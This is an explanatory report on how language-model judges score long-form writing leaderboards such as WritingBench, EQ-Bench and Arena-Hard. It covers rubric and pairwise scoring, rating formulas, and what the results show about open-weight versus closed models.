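# How reliably language models judge long-form writing, and what the judgments show about open and closed models

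## What these tests measure and which models they compare

A writing leaderboard ranks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, by the quality of the text they produce. Most leaderboards use an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to grade or compare texts by other models. The people who run the test give every model the same writing tasks, send the results to the judge, and rank the models by its marks or preferences.

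Long-form writing means output long enough for structure, consistency and development to matter, from about a thousand words up to a novella or a full report. People consult the leaderboards to find out which model writes best. They also cite them to argue more broadly that downloadable models now write as well as those sold only as a service.

### Why a model does the grading

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a test that includes both tasks with one correct answer and tasks without one. One task gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The answer is 0, which a line of code can check. Another task is "Compose an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii". Code can't check the response in the same way, because good posts might have little in common beyond their subject.

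Before language models could grade, researchers scored generated text by its overlap with a reference text that a person had written. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures the share of short word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, mostly measures the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. Overlap works tolerably when there are few ways to say something, as with a sentence from a train timetable. It fails for fiction because a story that opens on a ferry and one that opens in a courtroom may both suit the prompt, but a clumsy imitation of the reference will outscore both. Zheng and colleagues call such metrics ineffective for open-ended questions. In *HoWToBench*, a Chinese writing test with 1,302 tasks, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that tampering with a text, for instance by repetition, can distort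 its overlap scores. They found the same weakness in popular forms of LLM judging.

Human readers would notice the pastiche, but they are slow and expensive. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) hired experts to grade 640 research reports of about 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is perhaps half an hour's reading apiece. This cost roughly $2,260, or $3.50 a report. At that rate, grading one model's answers to a test of 1,200 prompts would cost over $4,000, and the grading would have to be repeated for every new model. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, put the cost of an LLM judge at $10 to $25 per model. Its tests used short chat answers, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to explain the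 appeal of LLM judges.

The method dates to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues first studied it systematically. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, with ten in each of eight categories, including writing. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged pairs of answers. When neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 and a human picked the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans. The often-repeated figure of "over 80%" agreement comes from this study.

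The figure depends on conditions that people often leave out when they repeat it. It excludes ties, which removes more than a third of the votes. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 66% of the time and the humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, where chance would give 33%. Agreement also rose as the gap between the two models widened, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

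The answers in MT-Bench were also short. Chen and colleagues found that they averaged 194 tokens, a paragraph or two, while the long texts in their own collection average about 9,250. People still cite the 80% figure to support using judges on texts that long. A judge of a long report has to catch contradictions between distant sections and assess whether the report is coherent and its coverage even, which MT-Bench hardly tested.

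### From prompt to leaderboard

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is a test with 1,239 prompts in six fields, including finance, law and literature. Two language models drafted the prompts, thirty annotators collected the documents that some prompts need, and five experts revised whatever was vague or unrealistic. A typical prompt might call for a market analysis based on an attached financial report, in a given style and length.

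The model under test writes an answer of up to 16,000 tokens. Another language model writes five criteria for that prompt, each with a name, a description and an explanation of what earns a high or low mark. For the market analysis, one criterion might be whether the answer uses the report's figures correctly, and another whether it keeps to the length limit. The judge then marks the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion and gives a reason for each mark. The answer's score is the average of the five marks, so marks of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 9 give 8.2. The model's score is the average over all the prompts, and the leaderboard ranks models by that score.

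In WritingBench's 2025 table, DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable model, came first with 8.55. The best model listed as proprietary, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, scored 8.37. Both have since been superseded, but claims about which model writes best usually rest on tables like this, where the top scores differ by a tenth or two and the details of the judging are easy to miss. The judge for this table was a small model that the researchers, many of them at Alibaba, had trained from one of the company's Qwen models. They also report capping its input at 2,048 tokens. If that is literally true, the judge received only a fraction of each of the longest answers.

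WritingBench uses rubric scoring, in which the judge grades one text at a time against stated criteria. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts written to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes also rating how much better it is. Arena-Write, a test of 100 prompts from *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), uses pairwise comparison to judge each model's answers against those of six baseline models. A formula then converts the win rates into an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

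A test's design affects what its published score means. A short-story test by the developer Lech Mazur, in which every story must include a set of required elements, at first averaged marks out of ten and later switched to comparisons. *Lech Mazur Writing*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that under the later design a model's rating can change even if its stories stay the same, because ratings depend on which other models are in the pool.

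EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a well-known leaderboard, has 32 prompts in areas such as humour and romance. According to *Spoiler Alert* (2026), it cuts every output at 4,000 characters, or about 700 English words, before scoring, so it tests only short pieces.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure, which for these tests is the quality of the writing. A judge that gives the same essay an 8 ten times in a row has shown that it is reliable, but not that its score reflects the essay's quality.

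If a judge adds the same amount to every score, the order of a leaderboard stays the same. The order can change when the error depends on the text, for example when a judge adds half a point to longer texts or to texts in a style like its own. Half a point would have been enough to reverse the order of the two WritingBench scores above, which were 0.18 apart. This kind of error, called a bias, favors the same kinds of text each time, so adding prompts or repeating the grading does not average it out.

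Validity is much harder to check than reliability, because there is no true measure of a story's quality to compare the score with. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It compared models' scores on three creative-writing leaderboards with their scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam in general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.87 for Chatbot Arena's creative-writing ranking (which comes from human votes), 0.77 for EQ-Bench and 0.47 for Mazur's test. A high correlation might mean that able models also write well, but it might equally mean that voters and judges reward something other than the writing. The differences between the correlations are large enough to suggest that the three leaderboards don't measure quite the same thing.

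### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Training a language model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers, and models are classed as open or closed by who can obtain those weights. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights. Current examples are DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and most of Alibaba's Qwen family. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can reproduce or study it. Examples are OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are available only through the maker's own service or licensed hosts.

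Nvidia's Nemotron models are an intermediate case, because Nvidia releases much but not all of the data behind them. Open weights can also come with conditions. Lambert notes that DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass a $20 million threshold.

People often use "open source" to mean only that a model can be downloaded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the formal definition of open source requires. The WritingBench table lists DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama as "open-source", though both are open-weight. So when a writing leaderboard seems to compare open-source models with closed ones, it is nearly always comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Some companies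 make both kinds. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but kept those of Qwen-Max private, and OpenAI, which sells GPT as a service, has released the weights of gpt-oss.

Price and control both matter in choosing between open and closed models. A publisher can run an open-weight model on its own machines, which lets it keep unpublished manuscripts in-house and prevents anyone else from altering or withdrawing its copy of the model. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at 60% of the price. But a general index doesn't show whether the cheaper model is good value for writing. In a test of professional knowledge work, probably the closest to report-writing among Mozilla's comparisons, the closed Claude Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3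 by 92 Elo points, the widest Elo gap on any test the two models shared.

Governments also have a stake in the answer. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A model's maker cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so a rule that binds only the providers of closed services can no longer contain an ability once an open-weight model has it. Lambert reports that supporters of open models argue, among other things, that wide access keeps power over the technology from concentrating in a few hands. That argument is weaker if open models are much worse at the work than closed ones.

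## Scoring a text against a rubric

WritingBench takes a plain average of its judge's marks. Other tests choose their criteria differently, weight them unequally or convert the average into something else. These choices can change which model ranks first.

### From marks to a model's score

A rubric consists of criteria and a scale, and some rubrics also have anchors, which describe the kind of text that deserves a given mark. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), a study of training models for creative association, a judge's prompt defines four levels for each criterion, from "Novice" to "Exceptional". A story reaches the top level for originality if its plot has "highly original, unpredictable twists".

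A judge model's prompt contains the rubric, the writing task and the text to grade. In the prompt from *Writing-RL* (2025), a paper on training models to write at length, a score of 20 out of 20 "represents a masterpiece". The judge has to skip criteria that don't apply, such as dialogue in a story without any, and ignore remarks that the tested model added after its story. It writes an analysis before giving marks, so that the marks can draw on it, and copies the criteria's names exactly so that a program can find them.

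The program then multiplies each mark m by its criterion's weight w and adds up the results. With k criteria and weights that sum to 1:

text score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

In WritingBench every weight is 1/5, and the mean over all the prompts is the model's score.

### Fresh criteria for every prompt

A general criterion such as fluency doesn't measure whether a legal opinion cites the clauses supplied with the prompt. Wu and colleagues therefore have Claude 3.7 write new criteria for each prompt, and human annotators review the criteria. For the judge, which they call a critic model, they retrained a small Qwen model on about 155,000 examples of Claude 3.7's marks.

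In the final version of their paper, which cuts the test to 1,000 prompts, the researchers report that this method agrees with human judgments 84% of the time, against 67% and 58% for two kinds of fixed criteria. The earlier version gives figures of 83%, 65% and 59% and describes how they measured agreement. For each of 300 prompts, annotators with a background in linguistics saw answers from two randomly chosen models and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then checked how often the automatic scores led to the same verdict.

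| Judge | One set of criteria for all prompts | One set per field, written by experts | Fresh set for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 69% | 40% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 59% | 87% |
| Trained critic | – | – | 83% |

The main comparison in that version is between the critic's 83% and Claude's 65% and 59%, so both the judge and the criteria differ. With the judge held constant, fresh criteria still beat the general set, by 22 points for Claude and 10 for ChatGPT. The experts' criteria for each field did worst, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the variety of tasks within a field.

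The 84% agreement is weaker evidence about close contests. Models' scores in the final results range from 3.20 to 7.91, so a random pair will often be lopsided, and agreement tends to be higher when one answer is plainly better. The critic also trained on WritingBench's prompts and criteria, with answers from some of the models it would later grade, so its agreement on unfamiliar prompts could be lower. The final version of the paper, unlike the first, describes the 2,048-token limit as a limit on generated output, so the critic probably received the long answers whole.

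### A story in eight chapters

Wu and colleagues found that most models stop at around 3,000 tokens, far short of what WritingBench allows. EQ-Bench Longform gets more text by having the model plan a story and then write it chapter by chapter in separate turns. The test consists of 12 stories of eight chapters each, according to *WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2026).

The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 20. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve criteria, six strengths (such as a compelling plot) and six faults (such as weak dialogue), while Lin and colleagues count fourteen. The choice of judge is separate from the rubric. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged EQ-Bench's companion test of emotional intelligence, and Rajendhran and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to apply the longform rubric to stories of their own.

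The final score runs from 0 to 100. A fault with a mark of r counts as 20 − r, so a story without the fault earns the full 20. Eleven criteria have a weight of one. The twelfth, "Forced Poetry or Metaphor", has a weight of five, which is 5/16 of the total weight, or 31%. Before weighting, the formula 20 × ((20 − r)/20)^1.7 replaces 20 − r for this fault, which lowers every mark except 0 and 20.

Rajendhran and colleagues found that the formula can reward very bad writing. After they trained a small model on human stories, its output became incoherent and far too long. GPT-5.4 gave it 2.7 out of 20 for coherence and 1.4 for plot. But its prose was so plain that it scored only 1.4 for forced metaphor. The formula turns that into about 17.7 and counts it five times, which supplied roughly 28 of the model's 41.9 points. The untrained version of the same model scored 7.7 for coherence and 9.8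 for plot, but its total was only 32.2. When the researchers weighted all twelve criteria equally, the trained model fell to 26.0 and the untrained one rose to 42.6.

### A percentile among human novels

Lin and colleagues have a judge score 4,000 popular Chinese web novels, each with more than 10,000 readers, and then report where a model's stories would fall among them. This shows how the stories compare with human writing, which an average of 8.2 out of 10 doesn't show by itself.

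A language model first summarises chapters of an existing novel, listing the main characters, plot points and important scenes. The model being tested then writes a chapter from each summary. DeepSeek-V3 scores the new chapter from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including sensory detail, distinctive dialogue and smooth transitions between scenes. The full test has 1,000 tasks, ten from each of 100 novels.

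Lin and colleagues combine the marks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of criteria along which the novels differ most. The weights are nearly equal, from 0.115 to 0.138, so the combined score is close to a plain average. A model's percentile is the share of human novels with a combined score no higher than its own, averaged over the test.

Ten of the 24 models scored above the 96th percentile. The open-weight Qwen3-235B ranked highest at 99.9, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 99.5 and the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 99.0. These figures don't show that the models write better novels than nearly all web novelists, because the models were given a plot that a human author had already worked out and a prompt that listed the eight criteria. They also usually wrote only 800 to 1,200 words at a time. Two of the criteria give higher scores for more rhetorical devices and sensory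 description, which a novelist might reasonably limit in a fast-moving chapter.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on prize-winning novels, which scored high. They also had three annotators rank models within small groups, and these rankings closely matched the judge's. The annotators compared models only with other models, so their agreement with the judge doesn't confirm its ranking of models above people.

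Percentiles also hide differences at the top, because so few human novels score that high. On Lin and colleagues' combined scale, Qwen3-235B scores 5.21 and GPT-4.1 scores 4.29, a gap of 0.92 but only 1.7 percentile points. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are only 0.61 apart on the scale but almost 28 percentile points apart, because many more novels score in the middle of the distribution, where these two models fall.

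### Why marks bunch near the top

Rubric marks tend to fall close together even without percentiles. Suppose a strict editor and a lenient LLM judge both grade the same two stories. Both are cleanly written and on topic, but story A has wooden dialogue and a stock plot. The marks are invented.

| Criterion | Editor: story A | Editor: story B | LLM judge: story A | LLM judge: story B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
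| Follows the prompt | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Grammar and clarity | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Structure | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Dialogue | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Originality | 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The editor's scores differ by 2.2 points and the LLM judge's by 0.4. Including two criteria that any competent story satisfies reduces both differences. The LLM judge also tends to avoid low marks, which removes most of the remaining difference from its scores. If one model writes the better story on only half the prompts and ties on the rest, its leaderboard lead will be 0.2 points.

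*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) works out that when a judge marks academic articles, the narrower the range of marks it uses, the larger a true difference between articles must be before it shows. Judges can use very little of their scale. When Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet filter Chinese texts with a coarse 1-to-5 rubric, about 98% of the roughly 124,000 marks were 3s or 4s.

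A rubric can cause scores to bunch together even when people do the marking. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of a Korean writing rubric, readers gave full marks for suitable register in 70 of 72 ratings of LLM essays. The rubric described only scores of 0 and 5 on that criterion, which gave readers little basis for separating an adequate essay from an excellent one. People can also see differences that automatic marks don't reflect. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) had an LLM judge and expert teachers evaluate classroom activities. All the systems scored near the maximum on several of the judge's criteria, but the teachers' comments identified clear differences in creativity and usefulness.

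A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it can no longer separate them. In June 2024 EQ-Bench replaced the first version of its Creative Writing benchmark because scores were "bunching at the top". Version 2 dropped some of the prompts that separated models least and switched to a different judge, but it still relied on rubric marks, and these also stopped separating the leading models. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, a blog post about version 3, describes the rubric score as less discriminating among top models. Version 3 ranks models by pairwise comparison and keeps the rubric score as a secondary measure.

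Between the two versions of the WritingBench paper, a retrained critic model widened the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max from 0.18 to 0.54. In 2026, Rajendhran and colleagues ran the benchmark's English literature tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, and four closed models scored between 9.1 and 9.5 out of 10. In a separate check, changing the judge to Gemini 3 Flash moved scores by up to half a point and swapped the top two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

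### What rubrics do well

A rubric can show developers where a text is weak, which a ranking alone can't. Rajendhran and colleagues found that the coherence score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell from about 10 out of 20 on requests for up to 4,000 words to about 6 on requests for 8,000 to 12,000. Lin and colleagues found that even strong models did poorly at giving several characters balanced attention and psychological depth.

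These diagnoses can be less detailed than they look. In WebNovelBench, a single underlying factor accounts for 75.6% of the variation in the eight marks. This may be because good novels are good in most respects, or because the judge forms one general impression and repeats it under eight headings, and the marks alone don't show which.

Rubric scoring also lets a developer grade one new model, or even one story, without collecting work from rival models. The scores are on a fixed scale, which makes them easier to combine with other tests. Epoch AI, for instance, needs fixed scales for its index of general ability, so it kept the old marks out of ten from Mazur's story test when the test switched to comparisons. But scores on a fixed scale stay comparable only if the judge and the prompts stay the same. DeepSeek-R1's WritingBench score fell from 8.55 to 7.70 between the two versions of the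 paper, and nothing suggests that the model's writing had got worse.

### Whether better criteria can repair the method

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that no finite list of criteria can reconstruct a judgment of a whole work. A story may succeed in a way the rubric's designer never anticipated, or because two elements that the rubric scores separately work well together. The paper also points out that a model can write a fluent explanation of why a passage is profound without being sensitive to what makes it so. In that case, the model's reasons for a score are weak evidence that the score is right.

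A rubric score can also miss something as simple as length. In Rajendhran and colleagues' comparison, which requested stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, Gemma 4 31B had the highest EQ-Bench Longform score of any open-weight model, though its stories averaged only 36% of the requested length. The judge wasn't given the requested length, so the shortfall didn't lower the score. The researchers counted words with a program and reported length separately.

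There is good evidence that better criteria would meet some of these objections. WritingBench's fresh criteria brought judges closer to human choices. Anchors also appear to help judges agree with one another. Rajendhran and colleagues compared three judges on EQ-Bench Longform's bare labels and on a rubric with anchors. Agreement, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.64 with the bare labels and 0.81 with the anchors. Their own rubric, Story Quality, gives up to 100 points for six strengths and deducts up to 151 for ten kinds of fault. The four closed models that scored within half a point of one another on WritingBench ranged from 48.5 to 72.4 on Story Quality. This range covers about 9% of the available scale, compared with 4% on WritingBench, although the prompts and the judge also differed.

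*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) goes further and drops overall marks. It argues that LLM judges can't reliably tell good writing from bad, so it measures how often first chapters pass checks for seven specific properties, such as whether the viewpoint stays under control and whether the protagonist's goal remains active. Narrow questions like these are probably easier to answer consistently, but a dull chapter can still pass all seven checks, and someone has to choose which properties to test.

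Better criteria can make scores more consistent and spread them out more, but they don't settle what good writing is. Rajendhran and colleagues had to add a penalty for overwrought language after models trained toward their rubric's strengths began producing purple prose. They also graded published human stories alongside the models' work. On an earlier version of their rubric, Story Quality, all three judges put GPT-5.4 above the human authors. On EQ-Bench Longform, whose criteria are bare labels, both Gemini judges put the human authors first, by 81.1 to 74.9 and 69.1 to 65.6. Some of the reversal may come from how the two rubrics weight their criteria. The judges' preference between human and machine fiction depended on the rubric, and readers wouldn't necessarily agree with the more detailed one.

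## Ranking models by pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison makes a judge choose between two stories, so it can show a preference even when the judge would score both 8.4. Each verdict covers only two texts, so a leaderboard has to combine thousands of verdicts into one ranking. The ranking must account for the strength of each model's opponents, because a model that met weak opponents would win more often than an equally good model that met strong ones.

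### The rating formula

Most leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every contestant a strength, s, and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Elo ratings, R, express the same relationship on the scale familiar from chess:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

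One unit of s equals about 174 Elo points.

| Elo lead | Expected share of comparisons won |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A 20-point lead can separate first place from second on a leaderboard, but it means the first-place model wins only 53 of 100 comparisons with the second.

The formula can also convert a win rate into a lead. If a model wins a share p of its comparisons with another, it leads by 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write fiction and had GPT-5.2 compare its stories with those of the original version. The trained model won 73.9% of the time, a lead of 181 points. A model trained by an existing method won 57.5% of the time, a lead of 52 points. Each test used 40 pairs of stories, and GPT-5.2 judged every pair seven times. The repeats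 make the verdict on each pair more stable but add no new stories, so the 280 comparisons provide less information than 280 different pairs would.

With three or more models, the results rarely fit the formula exactly. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A beats C in 70 of 100. The first two results each imply a lead of 100 points, which would put A 200 points above C, but a lead that large implies 76 wins, not 70. A program searches for the ratings that make the whole set of results most probable. Here they are 83, 0 and −83, which predict about 62, 62 and 72 wins. If a model loses every comparison, no finite rating fits best, and the software has to limit how low the rating can go.

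### Elo, Glicko and Thurstone

Strictly speaking, Elo is a way of updating ratings after each match. As *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) explains, beating a stronger opponent earns more points than beating a weaker one. The rule is:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result comes from the formula above, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. If K is 32, a model gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent and 29 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

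Each Elo update starts from the current ratings, so playing the same matches in a different order gives different final ratings. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) note in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that Chatbot Arena found Elo too noisy for this reason and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to all the results at once. Many leaderboards also use Bradley-Terry ratings but still call them Elo. For example, the "Elo Score" on EQ-Bench's test of emotional intelligence comes from a Bradley-Terry model.

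Glicko, another chess rating system, also records how uncertain each player's rating is. A newcomer's rating changes a lot after each match, then settles as results accumulate. Results against opponents with uncertain ratings count for less.

Thurstone's model, from 1927, assumes that the apparent quality of a contestant's work varies from piece to piece along a bell curve, and that the judge picks whichever piece seems better. Its predictions are nearly the same as Bradley-Terry's for closely matched language models, but differ more in lopsided matches. If a certain gap in quality gives the stronger side 64% of wins under both models, then at eight times that gap the weaker side wins about one comparison in 100 under Bradley-Terry and about one in 500 under Thurstone's model.

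### EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3

EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 combines rubric marks with Glicko ratings. An undated Japanese guide, *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?"), describes the procedure and quotes the benchmark's documentation.

The model under test answers each of 32 prompts three times, producing 96 pieces. To expose weaknesses that help the judge tell models apart, the prompts ask for things that language models do badly, including humour, romance, movement through physical space and unusual first-person narrators.

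Claude Sonnet 4 then marks each piece against a rubric. The rubric score gives a first estimate of the writing model's rating, which the program uses to choose opponents of similar strength. Close matches are more informative. In the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison's information about the gap between two models is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the stronger one wins. One even match gives about as much information as five matches that the stronger model would win 95% of the time. But models far apart on the leaderboard may never be compared directly, so the estimated gap between them depends on a chain of comparisons through the models in between.

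In each match, the judge compares two pieces on nine criteria, including originality, coherence and whether the piece follows the prompt. Three of the nine penalise clichés, showy vocabulary and gratuitous metaphor. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* also describes nine criteria with Claude Sonnet as judge. The judge records the margin of victory with one to five plus signs, and the Glicko calculation gives larger margins more weight. The program repeats the matches and recalculates the ratings until the model's position settles. This costs about $10 per model.

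A rating that weights margins does not simply predict how often a model wins. Suppose A beats B by one plus on each of six prompts and loses by four pluses on each of four others. A has won 60% of the comparisons, but B has 16 pluses to A's 6, so the rating could put B ahead. That may be sensible, since one terrible story can matter more than several slight advantages.

Finally, the program rescales the ratings so that DeepSeek-R1 scores 1500 and Ministral 3B, a small model, scores 200. Fixing these two anchors keeps the ratings from drifting as new models are added. It also means that readers can't apply the win rates in the table above directly to the published ratings. If the fitted gap between the anchors were 1,000 points, for example, the program would stretch it to 1,300. A published lead of 100 points would then correspond to 77 fitted points, and to a win rate of 61% instead of 64%.

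The 4,000-character cut is meant to stop longer pieces from winning on length alone. It may apply only to the pairwise matches. The same developer's test of emotional intelligence, EQ-Bench 3, shortens texts for pairwise comparison but usually leaves them whole for rubric marking.

The cut removes more than three-quarters of a 3,000-word story, including the ending. The judge can't assess whether the plot resolves, whether the middle drags or whether a character's motives change without explanation. If two stories differed only after the cut, the judge would have no basis for preferring the better one. A Creative Writing v3 rating is therefore evidence about prose and openings, not long-form structure. EQ-Bench Longform covers eight-chapter stories but ranks models by rubric marks, so neither leaderboard applies pairwise comparison to complete long texts.

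### Comparison against one baseline

A leaderboard of n models has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of comparisons needed to cover them all rises quickly as models are added. Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 173,250 comparisons per judge to compare 22 models with one another on 750 prompts. Comparing every model with a single baseline took 16,500.

Arena-Hard, a test that draws its prompts from Chatbot Arena, compares every model with a single baseline. The original version, described in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had 500 mostly technical prompts and used an early GPT-4 as the baseline. The judge reads each pair of answers in both orders, to offset any preference based on position, and chooses among five verdicts from much better to much worse. A Bradley-Terry calculation turns the verdicts into ratings and then into win rates against the baseline. Claude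 3 Opus scored 60.4, and the baseline scored 50 by definition. Version 2.0 adds 250 creative-writing prompts.

Researchers can change the baseline. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline for Arena-Hard, which is much harder to match than a GPT-4 from 2023. Arena-Hard scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same baseline, judge and prompts.

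*Zhiyin* (2025) tests Chinese writing with 280 cases across 18 kinds of task and reports its comparisons as scores. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 relative to GPT-4.1's answer, which is fixed at 5, and considers six criteria, including structure, style and depth. A 7 therefore means that the judge rated the answer better than GPT-4.1's, but not necessarily good. Current leading models would probably beat GPT-4.1 on most of the prompts, so their scores could crowd together near the top, as rubric scores do.

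Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters on Arena-Hard 2.0. They used each of the 22 models as the baseline in turn and compared the resulting rankings with the full ranking, which uses all the comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and the worst was o3, the strongest in the set. Their correlation figures imply that the ranking with Gemma as the baseline disagreed with the full ranking on the order of 5 of the 231 pairs of models, and the ranking with o3 as the baseline disagreed on 21.

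The strongest model, o3, made a poor baseline because it won too often. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't help rank the other models. A very weak baseline is also uninformative because it loses too often. Even with o3-mini, the most informative baseline, two models received different verdicts on only 61% of prompts on average, compared with 45% with o3.

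This waste limits how small a difference the test can detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if the better of two models comes out ahead on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, a test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with the most informative baseline and 1,370 with o3, but Arena-Hard has 750. Its 250 creative prompts, if they are as informative as the rest, are only just enough to detect a 60–40 advantage with the most informative baseline. Using margins of victory would help somewhat, because they separate a slight loss from a heavy one.

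Ranking models against a fixed baseline also assumes that if A does better than B against the baseline, A would beat B directly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on general instructions rather than writing tasks, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

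Differences of this size are enough to reorder close competitors. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, comparing them against a different one of the 20 each time, and only 20% of the models held the same place in every list. This measure is strict because two nearly tied models that swap places both count as having moved. They found no case in the overall results where model A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. In the trios they examined, however, preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of individual instructions, most often when all three models were similar.

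When Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other, the rankings came slightly closer to those of human voters. A tournament that matches each new model with opponents near its current rating did almost as well with fewer comparisons. EQ-Bench similarly matches models that are neighbours in the ranking, so this result gives some support to its design.

### Why a rating depends on the pool

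The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating changes none of its predictions, and whoever runs the test has to choose the zero point. Lech Mazur's story test, which now uses Thurstone-style ratings, sets their average to zero. Suppose three models in such a test are rated 100, 0 and −100, and a fourth joins 200 points above the leader. The average has to stay at zero, so the original three drop to 25, −75 and −175, though their stories and their results against one another have not changed.

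That shift does not affect the gaps between ratings, but new opponents can change those too. Suppose that A and B each win 50 of their 100 comparisons and so have equal ratings. Model C then joins. A beats C in 90 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100, perhaps because C's style exposes B's weaknesses. The ratings that best fit all three sets of results put A 77 points above B, which implies that A would win 61% of their comparisons, even though each won half of them.

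Anchor models fix the zero and the size of a point, but they would not stop A from moving ahead of B when C joined. A developer who wants a rating comparable with EQ-Bench's leaderboard therefore also has to load the project's file of past results, according to the Japanese guide. Without the file, the new model would be rated among a different set of models.

Epoch AI kept the old scores from Mazur's test because the new ratings depend on which models are in the pool. If it had mixed the two, a model could have seemed to improve because weaker rivals had joined. The frozen leaderboard dates from August 8, 2025, and covers 50 models, each with 500 stories of 400 to 500 words. Its scores remain comparable with one another, but it doesn't include later models.

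Ratings are useful even though they depend on the pool of models compared. Readers often need only a ranking of the models currently available, and Mazur's newer ratings can still show which of two current models usually wins. But comparing ratings across dates or leaderboards can mislead. Ratings of 1400 on one test and 1300 on another don't show which model writes better unless the two tests share a pool, a judge and a scale.

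### Readers with different tastes

Even within one pool, a single ranking can hide disagreement about what good writing is. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues object that the Bradley-Terry model treats every vote as if it came from the same average person. They give an example with two populations and six models, a to f. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, tastes are much more mixed, and everyone puts f fourth. Yet for any two models, the share of people who prefer the first to the second is the same in both populations. A Bradley-Terry calculation therefore gives both populations the same ranking, from a down to f.

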